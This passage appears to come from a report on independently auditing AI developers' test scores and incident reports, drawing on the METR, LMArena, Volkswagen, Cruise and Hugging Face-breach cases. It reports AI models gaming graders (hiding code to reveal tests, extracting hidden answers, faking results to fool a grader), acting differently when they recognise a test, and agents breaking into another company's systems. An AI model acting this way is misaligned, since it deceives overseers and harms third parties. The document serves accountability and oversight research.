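In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, got very different results from a single set of runs when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

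GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in an early submission to reveal the tests that would judge its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

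| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Two honest auditors with the same transcripts could therefore publish estimates that differ by a factor of 24, and the gap between their headline figures would look like strong evidence of fraud. METR adds that harness prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so a rerun with new instructions might change the amount of cheating as well as how it is treated.

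The imaginary developer could face the same question. If its model had passed four of the 23 tasks by exploiting the grader, marking them as failures would lower the score to 19, the score the forger wanted. The change would be honest if the team had written the rule beforehand and applied it to every run. It might still be a poor rule for a hacking test, because a model that breaks into its own grader has shown some of the ability the test is meant to measure. Publishing the score under both rules would let readers see how the choice affects the result.

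### Llama 4 and the model on the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. A different version of the model almost immediately took second place on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first attributed the ranking to the released model, then added a correction. Meta's announcement had credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version".

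LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder (2025), the customized version's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. Within days of getting the released version, LMArena had ranked it and found the gap between the two. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post that places the released version 32nd.

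A reader who saw "Llama 4 Maverick" near the top of LMArena's ranking had little reason to suspect that the name referred to a model nobody could download. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models, and that this one had "Experimental" in its name. Meta said that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat.

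Meta also faced a more serious accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* traces this to a post on a Chinese website by a supposed Meta employee, who claimed that managers had suggested mixing test sets into the model's later training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called the claim "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

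Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, reopened the matter in January 2026. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him telling the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit", and reports his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The admission embarrassed his own company, but he was leaving after a falling-out over its direction and had not worked on the model. In The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role*, he says a different group developed Llama 2, 3 and 4.

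Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores on particular benchmarks. The Meta statements reported by heise online and ITPro establish only that the company promoted a leaderboard score from a customised version, and Al-Dahle denied the rest. It remains unproven that Meta trained on test sets, swapped models on other benchmarks, or that anyone there agreed to deceive readers. Auditors could examine the first two claims by testing the released model on new questions of equal difficulty and asking for the hash of the model behind each published score.

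### Choosing the best of many submissions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of some two million Chatbot Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that LMArena let developers test several versions privately and leave the unwanted ones unpublished. Meta privately tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard.

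A developer can gain from this even if all its versions are equally good. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is, on average, above the true score. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine between them.

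LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly notes that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. With margins of about 21 points either way, two identical models' scores would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above its true level on average.

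The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In LMArena's simulation, the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending LMArena's position, objects that Singh and colleagues' simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality. It argues that a developer should choose a version that is better than the rest, and that new votes after release will gradually remove the part of the gain due to luck.

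This is a strong objection to the 100-point figure, but it doesn't answer the complaint about disclosure. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's early replies avoided that complaint. New votes also can't correct for a version that Meta or anyone else has tuned to please voters, since voters will like its style just as much the second time.

Other disputes are harder to resolve from outside. LMArena says that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew this, because they found no private models from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and LMArena has its own reputation to protect. LMArena also says it has always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard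 to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's place in the ranking.

The study did not show that Meta published the best of its 27 scores, because the researchers never saw the private versions' scores. To show that, an investigator would need those scores, or at least a registered list of the tests. LMArena's policy of September 2025 still allows private testing of several versions. But if a score comes from votes cast before the model's release, LMArena now marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This amounts to a small compulsory retest of the winning version, though the other versions' scores remain private.

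### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in the United States because their software detected when they were being tested. It recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive, and turned the pollution controls up for the test and down on the road. A second laboratory following the standard procedure would have got the same false result.

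The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to know how diesel cars performed in ordinary driving. It expected American models to do well and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. A team at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them in California, taking one as far as Seattle.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the legal limit |
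|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit on most routes |

Both Volkswagens met the limit in the California regulator's laboratory. The BMW, also a diesel, had low emissions on the same kind of roads, so neither the equipment nor California's hills could easily explain the Volkswagens' high emissions on the road. But the researchers did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating when they published the results in May 2014, because a fault or a badly designed system could also have caused the difference between laboratory and road emissions.

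Volkswagen offered such explanations for more than a year. It blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would fix them. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the difference. On 3 September 2015, about 16 months after the ICCT published the figures, Volkswagen admitted to the regulators that it had used cheating software. They made this public two weeks later. The cheating software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included conspiracy and obstruction of justice.

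The regulators made progress by testing each excuse. If the recall had fixed the problem, emissions should have fallen, but they didn't fall enough. Volkswagen also needed the regulators' approval to sell next year's cars. An AI auditor who finds a gap but has no such leverage may wait much longer for an explanation than the regulators' 16 months.

AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, without anyone having programmed them to. Kahn reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found more of this "evaluation awareness" in Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, than in any model it had observed before. Meta found early signs that the awareness might affect the model's behaviour on a small subset of tests, but concluded that this was no reason to delay the release. Nobody has accused Meta of building in the awareness. An auditor who reruns such a test under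 equally obvious conditions may get the same misleading result, so she also needs a version that resembles ordinary use, with realistic files, unhurried conversations and no prompt announcing an evaluation.

### What independence requires

The West Virginia team could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's help because anyone can get a car and drive it. An AI auditor usually needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer could use anything it provides to influence her.

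*Funding* should come from someone other than the developer, for the reasons the Gujarat experiment showed. The FrontierMath affair shows that who pays to create a test can matter as much as who pays the evaluator, particularly when the sponsor receives the questions.

*Access* should not depend on a favourable result. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says both sides understood the review to be about confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and METR warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. METR attached the same notice about these terms to its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An auditor would be in a stronger position with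 a right to publish its conclusions after removing trade secrets, and a neutral party to settle disputes about what counts as a trade secret.

Staff who helped design the original test should not repeat it, because they may defend their earlier choices. People who hope to work for the developer next year also have a reason to be lenient.

*Tools* should include at least one harness and one grading method that the developer did not supply. The drawback is that an auditor who doesn't know a model well may fail to bring out its full ability, and a developer can then fairly complain about the low score. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own coding harness, along with access to the model's private reasoning, which METR could not have obtained elsewhere. It makes sense to accept such help for one set of runs and do without it for another.

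### Who repeats developers' tests in 2026

Most outside testers of frontier models run new tests rather than repeat the developer's. METR uses its own coding tasks and Apollo Research its own scenarios, while government institutes in Britain, the United States and Singapore choose tests according to their priorities. These tests can contradict a developer's general claim that a model is safe or weak at hacking. They rarely show whether a specific reported score, such as 19 out of 40, was true, because nobody else has run the same 40 tasks. Epoch AI comes closer when it runs a public benchmark on which the developer has also published a score, as does LMArena when it collects new votes on a released model. Both mostly cover general ability, where developers want high scores, and leave out the confidential tests of dangerous ability, where developers want low scores.

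Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and that developers who grant more access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They want auditors to choose their own measures, and audit findings to expire automatically when their underlying assumptions stop being true. Rerunning evaluations on an old model provides little evidence about the model that replaced it. The second of their four assurance levels, which is above the best current practice, includes rerunning some of the developer's own evaluations.

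Rival developers have the skills and computers to repeat each other's tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models through an API, with some external safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models in many respects, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions designed to provoke false statements. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of these questions and made more mistakes.

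Both companies published unflattering results about themselves as well as each other, which suggests they were sincere. But neither checked the other's records, so they would not have noticed a falsified grade in an old system card. Each also knew its own models better, and an unfamiliar harness could have put the other company's models at a disadvantage. The access was also insecure. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's wider use of Claude in a dispute over its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

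A competitor has a reason to look for faults, which makes it hard to bribe. But rivals that test each other can agree to overlook each other's faults, and the result would look like two independent confirmations. A government institute could make such a deal riskier by repeating a random sample of both companies' tests.

<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the researcher supplied no pages on Volkswagen, the OpenAI–Anthropic tests, the sample-size and rate-comparison formulas, or a survey of who reruns evaluations in 2026. The first two rest on general knowledge and need checking against the ICCT and West Virginia University report, the US plea agreement and the two companies' posts; the formulas are standard and the figures were calculated for this section. Also from general knowledge: the possible causes of the o3 gap (compute, problem set, the lower score shown in December 2024) and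 the testing by government institutes. An earlier section, following Trask and colleagues, says that a developer published the top scorer of 27 variants; Singh and colleagues did not see the private scores, so that sentence should be softened. -->

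## Checking incident reports against outside evidence

An auditor who doubts a test score can give the model the same tasks again, but she can't repeat an incident. In the earlier example, the imaginary developer's model copied a customer's private files to an outside server. By the time the auditor arrives, the customer has changed its passwords and the developer has updated the model. Even the old model might act differently if it faced the same situation again. Her best evidence is any record of the incident that the developer's staff can't edit.

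| Trace | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's logs | When the intrusion began and which files left | The intruder may have deleted entries, and the victim may want to exaggerate |
| Cloud and network records | How much data moved, when, and between which machines | Usually not what the data contained; providers may keep them only for weeks |
| Customer complaints | The earliest time at which the company could have known | Staff may not have read them when they arrived |
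| Video | The order of events and where things were | One angle, and often an unreliable clock |
| Device data | Speed, commands and sensor readings | The manufacturer often holds the only copy |
| Reports to other authorities | Whether the company gave everyone the same account | Agencies may never compare them |

### Matching the timelines

The auditor should collect the outside records before she reads the developer's report. She then builds a separate timeline from each source, ideally with a different person working on each. If she started from the developer's account and looked for confirmation, she would tend to fit every outside event into that account. To align the timelines, she uses an event that appears in several of them, such as the moment the model lost access.

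She compares the timelines and lists the events that the report omits, the times that differ by more than the clocks can explain, and the statements that became narrower from draft to draft. In the imaginary case, the customer's firewall recorded 3,400 files leaving between 2:10 and 2:55 a.m. The customer emailed the developer at 3:20, and the cloud company's records show another transfer at 5:30. The official report includes only one transfer of "some files", which staff discovered at 9:00.

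The incident report omits the 5:30 transfer, and its discovery time conflicts with the email, but neither proves deceit. Perhaps nobody opened the email until the support desk started work at 9:00, which the auditor can check in the email system.

The auditor may learn more from the report's drafts. The engineer wrote that the model had copied 3,400 files, including medical records. Her manager changed this to "customer files", and a lawyer changed it to "some files". Each edit is defensible by itself, and editors often narrow a claim because it turned out to be wrong. The auditor therefore asks what each editor had learned since the previous draft. If nobody had learned anything new, the edits removed true information.

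She also notes beside each statement what its author knew at the time. An honest mistake can become a lie within hours if its author repeats it after learning it is false, as a case from San Francisco shows.

### What Cruise's staff knew

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

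Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of its regulators.

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and told the investigators he had some understanding of the dragging. His pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity, who had studied the car's technical data, wrote in a channel with 77 employees that he thought the car had moved one or two car lengths with the woman beneath it. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 where the movement was discussed. At 6:28 the staff received a 45-second video from the car's nine cameras that showed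 the dragging, and the senior leaders discussed the movement at 6:45.

The messages were stored in universal time, seven hours ahead of San Francisco. An investigator who overlooked this would place the 3:45 a.m. message at 10:45 a.m., 15 minutes after Cruise's meeting with the federal regulator began, and might then clear people who had known for hours.

### What officials heard and saw

Cruise briefed five sets of officials on 3 October. Its staff planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions.

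| Officials | What Cruise's staff told them about the dragging | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 9:05 a.m. | Nothing | The video, with connection problems |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 10:30 a.m. | Nothing | A video that cut out before the car moved again; a full copy at 1:40 p.m. |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 11:30 a.m. | Nothing, though some recall a technical term for pulling over | Disputed: most of Cruise's staff recall the full video, while the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop |
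| CPUC, by telephone, about 12:30 p.m. | Nothing | No video; Cruise's employee says he offered it, and the CPUC's analyst denies this under oath |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Confirmed it when asked | The full video, several times, without technical trouble |

At the last meeting, where the video played properly, officials noticed that the car moved again and asked about it at once. Two Cruise employees who were seeing the full video for the first time also noticed. The DMV's officials therefore probably did not see the end of the video clearly, whichever file Cruise played. A forensic search of the presenter's computer did not establish which file that was. Some of Cruise's staff instead suggested that the DMV's officials had looked away in shock.

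Cruise's staff had expected questions about the car's movement and had an answer ready. A colleague's notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting record the deputy general counsel's view that the movement was the "biggest issue candidly". NHTSA's officials did not know enough to ask about it, and after the meeting someone marked the question "[Not discussed]" in the talking points. During the meeting, the director of systems integrity either said or agreed that the last thing anyone would want is to move a car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, but nobody added that the car had already moved with the pedestrian underneath.

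### What the written statements left out

NHTSA required a report within a day that included "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal drafted it and sent it to two lawyers and the communications director for approval. Both lawyers already knew that the car had moved. The edits changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, and nobody discussed adding that the car had dragged her. The paralegal says he didn't know about the dragging.

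| When | What Cruise stated | What its staff knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 12:16 a.m., 3 October | Notes for the press: the car stopped completely right after the impact | The writers did not know it had moved again |
| Morning and afternoon, 3 October | The same sentence, to several news outlets | Senior communications staff knew it was false |
| 2:37 p.m., 3 October | One-day report to NHTSA, without the dragging | Both lawyers who received the draft knew |
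| 10 October | Ten-day report: no updates | A magazine had reported the dragging four days earlier |
| 19 October | Answers to the CPUC: the car tried to pull out of its lane | The enclosed video showed the dragging, but the text left it out |
| 3 November | Thirty-day report: the car pulled her forward | The DMV had suspended Cruise's permit |

Cruise's rules made the ten-day omission easy. The paralegal needed approval to add a fact but not to report "no updates". He asked colleagues whether there was any news, and one who had been trying to reach the police answered no. That colleague later explained that he had meant only that there was no news about the woman's condition. An AI developer with the same rule could keep a false incident record in place without a conspiracy. It should require approval from someone who has seen the evidence before anyone reports that nothing has changed.

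Comparing one person's messages with each other can reveal as much as comparing documents. One of the lawyers wrote on 3 October that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Later that month, he wrote in a draft answer for a staff meeting that Cruise had shown NHTSA the full video during the briefing. Cruise did not use the draft. He may have forgotten, but an investigator should show him both messages and ask why they differ.

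### How the dragging became public

One of Cruise's engineers had pointed out on the first morning that outsiders could discover the dragging by comparing footage from before the impact with a bystander's video of where the car ended up. A San Francisco politician told a *Forbes* reporter about it, and the reporter asked Cruise about it on 5 October. Cruise chose not to respond, and *Forbes* published the story the next day. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, partly because Cruise had omitted the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles.

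In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. It signed a deferred prosecution agreement that required a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance programme and yearly reports. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and the CPUC fined it $112,500. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, probably far less than the suspension cost the company.

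### Whether Cruise's staff colluded

Cruise's senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45 a.m. and explicitly decided to withhold it from the press and keep the original statement. One employee messaged another that the leaders were leaning towards silence unless they were "backed into a corner". The head of communications argued that Cruise had no duty to tell reporters everything. That may be true, but it doesn't excuse continuing to give them a sentence that senior colleagues knew was false.

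The evidence of an agreement to deceive regulators is much weaker. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that anyone intended to mislead them. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise was one of the firm's clients, and the firm did not interview the regulators. Ten months later Cruise admitted criminal intent, which rules out an innocent mistake. But the admission doesn't establish that two people agreed, because a company can be guilty through one employee's conduct, and the prosecutors' announcement doesn't name any employee who had that intent.

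Cruise sent NHTSA the full video 57 minutes before it filed the false report, which would have been strange for conspirators to do. It also answered the fire department truthfully. However, some employees recalled a colleague expressing relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, in words to the effect of "we dodged a bullet". Those accounts are second-hand, and they concern the DMV meeting, not the report to NHTSA. But they suggest that people who knew the DMV had missed something were content to leave it that way, which could amount to a tacit agreement.

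This evidence proves a widespread failure to correct the record, but not an explicit plan to deceive the regulators. A tacit agreement is possible. More than 100 people knew about the dragging, but most never saw the report and may have assumed it was complete. An investigator should count people as possible colluders only if they knew a fact and also knew that the record left it out.

### The breach of Hugging Face

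In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, then examined OpenAI's internal records as outside reviewers. Nothing they published suggests that OpenAI's staff falsified a record, but their work shows how far an outside review of an AI incident can currently go.

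Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They spoke in some depth with nine of OpenAI's researchers.

The agents had left messages for one another on an improvised board inside OpenAI's software storage. According to Redwood Research, the investigators received about 1.2 million entries from this board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators raised concerns about completeness, it gave them a larger set, which included nearly every transcript from the main week that mentioned the board's address. Selecting transcripts by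 the board's address was better because it did not depend on anyone's idea of what the attack looked like.

To see what was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of it. This is a good test of completeness because two systems recorded the same events. However, both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the test could not show whether anyone there had removed the same events from both.

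Much remained beyond their reach:

- They could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign of redaction but had to rely largely on its word.
- The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them.
- OpenAI had moved to a fresh copy of the storage software on 6 July while fixing a security problem, which by its account erased the earlier messages.
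- About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained results that the agents themselves had faked to test ways of fooling an automated grader. The investigators found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler ones.

The last item is unusual because the AI system under investigation was among the possible forgers of the record. Hugging Face's server logs would be an obvious cross-check, but the agents had spread through its systems too. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, for much of their reading, and acknowledged that it could have misled them.

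OpenAI let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using such boards since May. The agreed questions were almost entirely about the agents. The investigators did not assess how well OpenAI had investigated the breach, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report on it. Quinn Emanuel could reconstruct what Cruise's staff knew at each hour because it read their messages. The OpenAI review was not meant to establish what staff knew, so it can't show when they first learned of the breach or whether their reports were complete.

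OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. They also admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about the text. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates crashes.

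METR wants more access in future. It says outside researchers need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To detect collusion, researchers would also need the staff's messages and the victim's logs.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

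The checks so far start from an incident that somebody has noticed. An auditor can estimate how many incidents a company failed to log by borrowing a method from biologists, capture-recapture. Biologists catch some fish from a lake, mark them and put them back. If 40 per cent of a second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 40 per cent of the fish in the lake.

Suppose a company logs 40 incidents in a year, and customers, journalists and researchers list 25, of which 10 also appear in the log. The log caught 10 of the outsiders' 25, or 40 per cent, so its 40 entries should be about 40 per cent of the total:

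N = (company's list × outsiders' list) / matches = 40 × 25 / 10 = 100.

The two lists together contain 55 different incidents, which leaves about 45 that neither side recorded. The estimate is rough because there are so few matches. A common correction for small numbers lowers the estimated total from about 100 to 96, with a 95 per cent interval of about 60 to 132.

The method assumes that an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Staff who want to hide incidents will break that assumption, because they can't easily leave out those that are already public. If they favor public incidents, their log of 40 may include 20 of the outsiders' 25. The estimated total then falls to 40 × 25 / 20 = 50, which makes the log look more complete. There may still have been 100 incidents, with staff logging 20 of the 25 public ones and only 20 of the other 75.

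An auditor can reduce this bias by separating the incidents that were public when staff closed the log from those that surfaced later. Suppose 18 of the 25 were already public and staff logged all 18, but logged only two of the seven that surfaced later. The log's other 22 entries are then about two sevenths of the incidents that were not yet public, which suggests 22 × 7 / 2 = 77 of those and 95 in total. An estimate based on two matches is very uncertain, but it is enough to show that the figure of 50 is unreliable. The comparison also requires proof of when staff made each entry, which an append-only log can provide.

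Mistakes in matching can instead make the estimate too high. If the auditor misses three of the original ten matches because the lists give different dates, the estimate rises from 100 to 143. The two lists must also use the same definition of an incident. If outsiders count every rude answer and the company counts only security breaches, the estimate is meaningless.

Even a good estimate doesn't show why incidents are missing. Staff may have hidden them, or nobody inside the company may have noticed them. The auditor should therefore begin with the 15 incidents that outsiders listed but the company did not. For each, she can ask who received the first alert and what happened to it.

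### The laws on reporting AI incidents

Three laws require, or will soon require, developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. They differ in when the reporting period starts and how they treat false statements.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
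| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| False statements | Forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith | The attorney general can seek penalties for them | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to official requests |
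| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU law also has reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the main duties for those systems do not apply yet.

New York's ordinary deadline is shorter, but a team could delay the start of the 72 hours by not formally concluding that an incident occurred. California counts from discovery, which makes this kind of delay harder, though staff can still argue about what they had discovered. Under either law, an investigator needs the time of the first alert or complaint from a source outside the team.

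The definitions of a reportable incident may matter more than the reporting deadlines. California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore have no duty to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

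A report like Cruise's, which described the collision but not what followed, would be easiest to punish under the EU's rule on incomplete answers, provided an official had asked for the information. In California the developer could argue that it had acted reasonably and in good faith, and the dispute would depend on who knew what and when. Prosecutors had an advantage against Cruise because NHTSA had asked on its form for events before, during and after the crash. Asking on AI incident forms what the system did after staff first noticed the problem would make a similar omission harder to excuse.

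California also lets members of the public report incidents to the same state office that receives the developers' reports, and it protects some employees who report dangers. The office can check the developers' reports against these outside reports. It could also compare each developer's report with what that developer told other regulators, since Cruise's regulators did not all receive the same account on 3 October.

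<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the researcher supplied no pages on the Australian Medicare portal case, so it is missing here and needs new research. The passages on capture-recapture and on SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act rest on general knowledge and calculation; check the laws against their current texts, especially the amended RAISE Act's wording on deadlines and false statements and the EU's postponement of high-risk duties. The CPUC's penalty of $112,500 comes from the researcher's note on Transport Topics, not from the excerpt itself. That Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI traced it also needs a page of its own. -->

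## Helping insiders to report

An auditor can estimate how many incidents are missing from a log, but an employee may know which ones and who left them out. Accounting Today reports that tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in the ACFE's 2026 survey, and that more than half of the tips came from employees. CFO Brew reports that tips were almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audits, the next most common method.

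ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) reports that customers supplied 21 per cent of tips and vendors 11 per cent. An AI developer's vendors include outside evaluators and the contractors who maintain its servers, so a reporting channel open only to employees could miss many tips. At Sellafield, an agency contractor noticed the copied measurements.

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022) compared organisations with and without a fraud hotline. Frauds typically lasted 12 months at those with a hotline and 18 months at those without, and the median losses were $100,000 and $200,000 respectively. Hotlines may explain part of the difference, but companies that set one up probably have better controls in other ways too. A hotline can take written reports as well as calls. ACFE reports that 46 per cent of tipsters in the 2026 survey used a web form, 34 per cent email and 23 per cent the phone.

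### When the company benefits from the fraud

Most of the ACFE's cases are thefts from an employer, which has an interest in catching the thief. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds more like a falsified evaluation, in which the company deceives outsiders. They traced who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17 per cent of detections, the media and industry regulators for 13 per cent each, auditors for 10 per cent and the SEC for 7 per cent.

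Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. US law lets a private person sue over false claims on public funds and keep a share of what the government recovers, usually 15 to 30 per cent. These suits are most useful in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there and 14 per cent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed as a result.

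### Why one likely defector unsettles the rest

Many of the people who know most about a scheme belong to it. Competition authorities persuade such people to talk by offering leniency, which means that the first participant to confess escapes punishment. A participant who weighs only his own interests will report if

R + qP > C + G,

where *R* is any reward, *P* the punishment he avoids by confessing, *q* the chance that somebody else will report first, *C* the cost of reporting, and *G* what he gains by keeping quiet.

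Suppose four people at the imaginary developer have concealed a second run of the hacking test. Reporting would cost three of them $250,000 each, made up of the $150,000 they gain from silence and $100,000 in legal bills and lost career prospects. It would cost the run operator $400,000. All four face a punishment equivalent to $500,000, and there is no reward for reporting. Each believes the other three have a 5 per cent chance apiece of reporting, so *q* is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Avoiding that risk is worth about $71,000 to each of them, far less than reporting would cost, so all four stay silent.

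Then the analyst quarrels with his manager and starts looking for another job. His colleagues now put the chance that he will report at 60 per cent. For the grader, *q* rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.95², or 64 per cent, and avoiding the risk is worth about $320,000, so she should report. The run operator has more to lose, so suspecting only the analyst wouldn't be enough to make him report. But if he thinks the grader is also 60 per cent likely to report, *q* reaches 85 per cent and avoiding the risk is worth $424,000, so he should report too, even if the analyst never intended to say anything.

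A reward can have the same effect without a quarrel. A $200,000 reward raises the original $71,000 to $271,000, which gives everyone except the run operator a reason to report. He has a reason too if he thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that one of the others will report first.

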